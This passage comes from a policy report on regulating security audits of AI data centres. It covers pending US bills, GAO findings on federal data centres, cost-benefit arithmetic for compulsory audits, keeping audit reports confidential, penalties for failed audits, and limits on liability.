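Since the US programme ended, no regime in the table has covered all three parts. An operator could combine a NIS2 audit with the customer checks in US export law, but would still have to commission any tests that neither requires.

Congress may fill part of the gap. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues for a federal framework that would update data-centre security and simplify the mix of state and sector-specific rules. The pending bills are narrower. The Chip Security Act concerns the diversion of exported chips, and the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, according to Lau and colleagues, would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

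The FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI, is closer to an audit law. Its co-author Lori Trahan is rewriting it to include disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. The audits would cover how developers build AI, but might not cover the buildings where they work. The rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

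### Federal agencies' own data centres

The US government has struggled to meet security requirements at its own data centres. GAO's *Federal Data Centers*, published on 18 November 2026, reviewed 21 agencies. Only four had fully addressed the requirements for information and physical security, and none had fully addressed every requirement that applied to it, according to MeriTalk (2026).

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the requirements in January 2025. Agencies had until 14 January 2026 to meet them at centres they ran, and sometimes longer at centres run by contractors. GAO assessed the agencies as of August 2026. The requirements expired on 30 September, so GAO made no recommendations to the agencies and instead asked Congress to consider renewing or replacing the underlying law.

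GAO examined policies, procedures and plans and interviewed officials. An agency could have fallen short because of missing paperwork, so the result does not mean that intruders could enter the server rooms of the 17 agencies that fell short. The other four had complete plans but may still have been insecure.

Another problem is that agencies can overstate their compliance in their own reports. In *FDCEA Compliance Report* (2025), one agency answered "yes" when asked whether it followed the government's process for managing physical security risks, but explained that nearly every data centre did and that it would follow up with the exceptions. GAO also found that agencies' documents did not always support their claims to use automated monitoring.

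GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) examined federal agencies' inventories of networked devices, including those in building maintenance systems. Agencies had to finish their first inventories by September 2024. Two years later, only seven of 22 civilian agencies met all three inventory requirements. Agencies cited technical difficulties, limited resources and competing priorities, and GAO also blamed OMB for failing to issue updated guidance.

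These reviews show that written rules and deadlines may not be enough. GAO had no comparable group that faced penalties, so the reviews can't measure how much better the agencies would have done with them.

AI companies also have different incentives from agencies. A company can lose customers, pay a fine out of its profits or lose access to chips, while fining an agency mostly moves public money around. An AI company has a commercial reason to protect its models, but it may be racing a competitor, and its managers may prefer to spend money on more accelerators. The share of agencies that failed is therefore a poor forecast of the share of AI companies that would fail.

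Inspections of private defence contractors are a closer comparison, because the government can take away their access to classified work. Even so, ExecutiveGov reported that the responsible agency had 1,032 open vulnerabilities on record in September 2025. That figure shows that a regulator needs enough staff to follow up on what inspectors find, but judging whether enforcement works would also require knowing the number of sites and how serious each vulnerability is.

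### The case for making audits compulsory

If outsiders bear part of the loss from a security failure, the operator has too little reason to prevent it. A government can then justify requiring audits, provided that they find faults the operator would otherwise leave in place and that their benefits exceed their costs.

The case for regulating security to protect outsiders depends on what goes missing. When a thief steals accelerators from a lorry, the owner or its insurer bears most of the loss, so governments have little need to require precautions. A stolen model can harm people who had no contract with the developer, for example if criminals use it to attack hospitals, but the extra harm may be small if they could have downloaded a similar model for free. The case is strongest for diversion, because the operator may profit from it while the public bears the security risk.

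A developer might spend too little on protecting a model because others would bear part of the loss if it were stolen. In an invented example, a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $6 billion, and a security measure costing $30 million a year would reduce the annual chance of theft from 3% to 2%. The measure would save the developer an average of only $20 million a year, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy it, even though it would save the developer and everyone else combined an average of $80 million a year.

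Underspending is not inevitable, however. If the theft would cost the developer $4 billion, the same measure would save it $40 million and be worth buying without any law. Large tenants can also demand better security in their contracts, and insurers can charge careless operators more. These pressures work best when customers can judge how good the security is. But a tenant may not be able to inspect the management network, and an operator that expects to fail an audit has little reason to volunteer for one.

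Instead of compulsory audits, courts could make companies pay for the harm they cause to outsiders. But victims may never learn which stolen model a criminal used, and a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets and insurance. Courts would also award damages only after the theft, when nobody can recover the weights.

Audits find some faults, especially missing chips, unsafe connections and slow guards. They are less reliable at detecting a well-hidden owner or predicting whether a top intelligence agency could break in. Requiring audits can also make them worse if companies may choose the cheapest auditor. An audit law should therefore specify what the auditor must test.

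Finding a fault is useful only if someone repairs it, so the calculation should include the cost of repairs. Suppose an annual audit of the example site costs $5 million, including staff time and disruption, and a theft would cause a total loss of $8 billion. The audit would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of theft by about 0.06 percentage points. If the necessary repairs cost another $30 million a year, the reduction would have to be about 0.44 points.

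The case for compulsory audits would be weaker if theft did less harm to outsiders. If they stood to lose $500 million instead of $6 billion, the audit and repairs together would have to reduce the annual chance of theft by 1.4 percentage points, almost half of the original 3%. No one has reliable figures for these losses or for how much an audit would reduce the risk, so the case depends more on judgement than it might appear from these calculations.

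The relative cost of an audit also depends on the site's size. At the earlier price of $25,000 per accelerator, 800 H100s are worth $20 million. A $5 million annual audit would cost a quarter of that, compared with 0.2% of the value of the example site's accelerators. A smaller site could have a cheaper audit, but the cost would not fall in exact proportion to its size, because the auditor would still need to test the management network and the building.

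Compulsory audits could also drive some developers to countries with weaker rules. The abolished US programme offered a way to limit this because it tied security to the supply of chips, which foreign sites also needed. If a regulator has the staff and powers to follow up, the argument on balance supports compulsory audits for very large clusters and for sites that hold especially dangerous models, but not the same audits for every data centre.

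### Keeping audit reports away from attackers

A good audit report could save an attacker months of work. The report on the example site would describe a route from a rented server to the developer's checkpoints and explain why the night guards arrive too late. Compulsory audits increase the risk from a leak because a regulator might hold reports on dozens of sites in one place.

In January 2024, hackers broke into an online system where the US cybersecurity agency CISA kept information about high-risk chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had removed any data, but warned companies that the hackers might have had access to plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments.

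One remedy is to produce three versions of the report:

- The public version gives the site's target level, the auditor's opinion, the level of assurance and the date.
- The regulator's version adds the seriousness of each fault, the repair deadline and whether the operator met it, but leaves out the technical steps needed to exploit it.
- The full version stays on an isolated system at the site, where the regulator's specialists can read it.

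If a serious fault has not been fixed, the public version may also need to wait, because even an unexplained adverse opinion can attract attackers. The delay should have a limit, such as 90 days, so that an operator cannot hide a bad result indefinitely by not finishing the repairs. Tenants with valuable models need an earlier private warning because they may want to move those models.

The law should also protect the full version from public-records requests and restrict what officials can copy. American nuclear rules provide a precedent by limiting access to detailed information about plant security, while the regulator still publishes summary results from its security inspections.

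Keeping audit reports secret makes it hard for outsiders to detect a careless auditor or a regulator that keeps forgiving the same company. An inspector general or another independent body could read a sample of full reports and publish statistics on overdue repairs. Restricting access to the reports reduces the risk of a leak but can't remove it. The remaining risk should be weighed against that of leaving the faults undiscovered, since a capable attacker may find them without a report.

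### After a failed audit

Most failures should lead to a deadline for fixing the problem rather than an immediate fine. Three days might be enough to close a route from tenants' machines to the management network, while replacing a badly designed fence could take six months. The operator would need temporary protection until the fix is complete, such as an extra guard patrol. The auditor should then repeat the failed test instead of accepting a letter saying the work is done.

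A fine is useful when an operator misses the deadline or conceals the fault. To deter a company that cares only about money, the expected fine has to exceed what the company saves by doing nothing. If skipping a measure saves $30 million and the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing, the fine has to be more than $60 million. New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation would not be enough. A fine of 3% of annual turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

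Civil penalties under US export law can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Regulators can impose most civil penalties without proving that the company knew it was breaking the law, although knowledge usually makes the penalty heavier. An operator could therefore be penalized for serving a tenant without a required export license, even if it had passed every security test.

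Penalties should be lighter for companies that report their own mistakes, because auditors will miss some mistakes. BIS encourages voluntary disclosure of possible breaches of its older controls on remote use. Katten advises companies to speak to a lawyer before disclosing, which suggests that they cannot count on lenient treatment. Clear rules on how much disclosure reduces a penalty would make it less risky for companies to report.

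Revoking a licence is a stronger sanction but can harm innocent tenants. If a regulator closed the example site because of a single reseller, hundreds of other customers would lose their computing power. The regulator could instead stop the operator from taking new tenants or buying more accelerators, and order it to suspend the reseller. A complete shutdown would make sense if the operator kept falsifying records or refusing to let inspectors in.

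Halting a training run is the hardest choice. At $2 per accelerator-hour, stopping the developer's 70,000 accelerators for 30 days would cost about $101 million in lost computing. An outdated security policy would not justify that loss, but it might be justified if testing had shown an open route to a highly dangerous model, especially if an intruder could already be using it.

Even then, the regulator should first ask whether a smaller step would work. The operator could cut the site's outside connections, remove the suspicious tenant or block traffic between the management network and the checkpoints while training continued. If none of these would contain the danger, the regulator could order a halt, but only until the auditor has confirmed the repair. The developer should have the right to a fast appeal, because a mistaken order could cost it more than $3 million a day.

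Very harsh penalties can backfire. An auditor who knows that one adverse finding will close a site may describe the fault more gently, and the operator may conceal more. Penalties that increase with each missed deadline put less pressure on the auditor to soften the first report.

### Whether a passed audit should limit liability

Some companies would accept audits more readily if passing protected them in court. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against certain lawsuits over injury or property damage. Under a narrower Ohio law, in force since 2018, companies that follow a recognised security framework, such as ISO/IEC 27001 or SP 800-53, have a defence against some lawsuits over stolen personal data.

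Such protection rewards companies for investing before anything goes wrong and gives them a clearer idea of what a court will expect. Without it, a company might fear that a thorough audit would mainly supply evidence for people who later sue it. That fear matters most when audits are voluntary, since a company can avoid creating the evidence by not hiring an auditor. Lawmakers have less reason to offer immunity in exchange for participation when audits are compulsory.

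Complete immunity would give operators a reason to look for a lenient auditor and to stop improving after passing an audit. It would also leave victims to bear losses that a careless company could have prevented.

A more limited rule would let a court treat a passed audit as evidence that the company took reasonable care, but let the victim show otherwise. The protection should cover only what the auditor tested. If the example site passed a remote intrusion test but the auditor never examined its contractors, the pass should not protect the operator after a bribed technician stole the weights. A company should also lose the protection if it misled the auditor, ignored a known fault or failed to report a major change.

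The same limits should apply when a regulator considers a penalty. Recently passing an audit could justify a smaller fine for an honest mistake, but should not excuse an operator that knowingly rented computing power to a forbidden customer. Auditors should also be liable for fraud and serious negligence, and be required to carry insurance. If they were never liable for careless opinions, a company could buy legal protection from an auditor with little to lose, but few auditors would accept the work if they were liable for every later theft.
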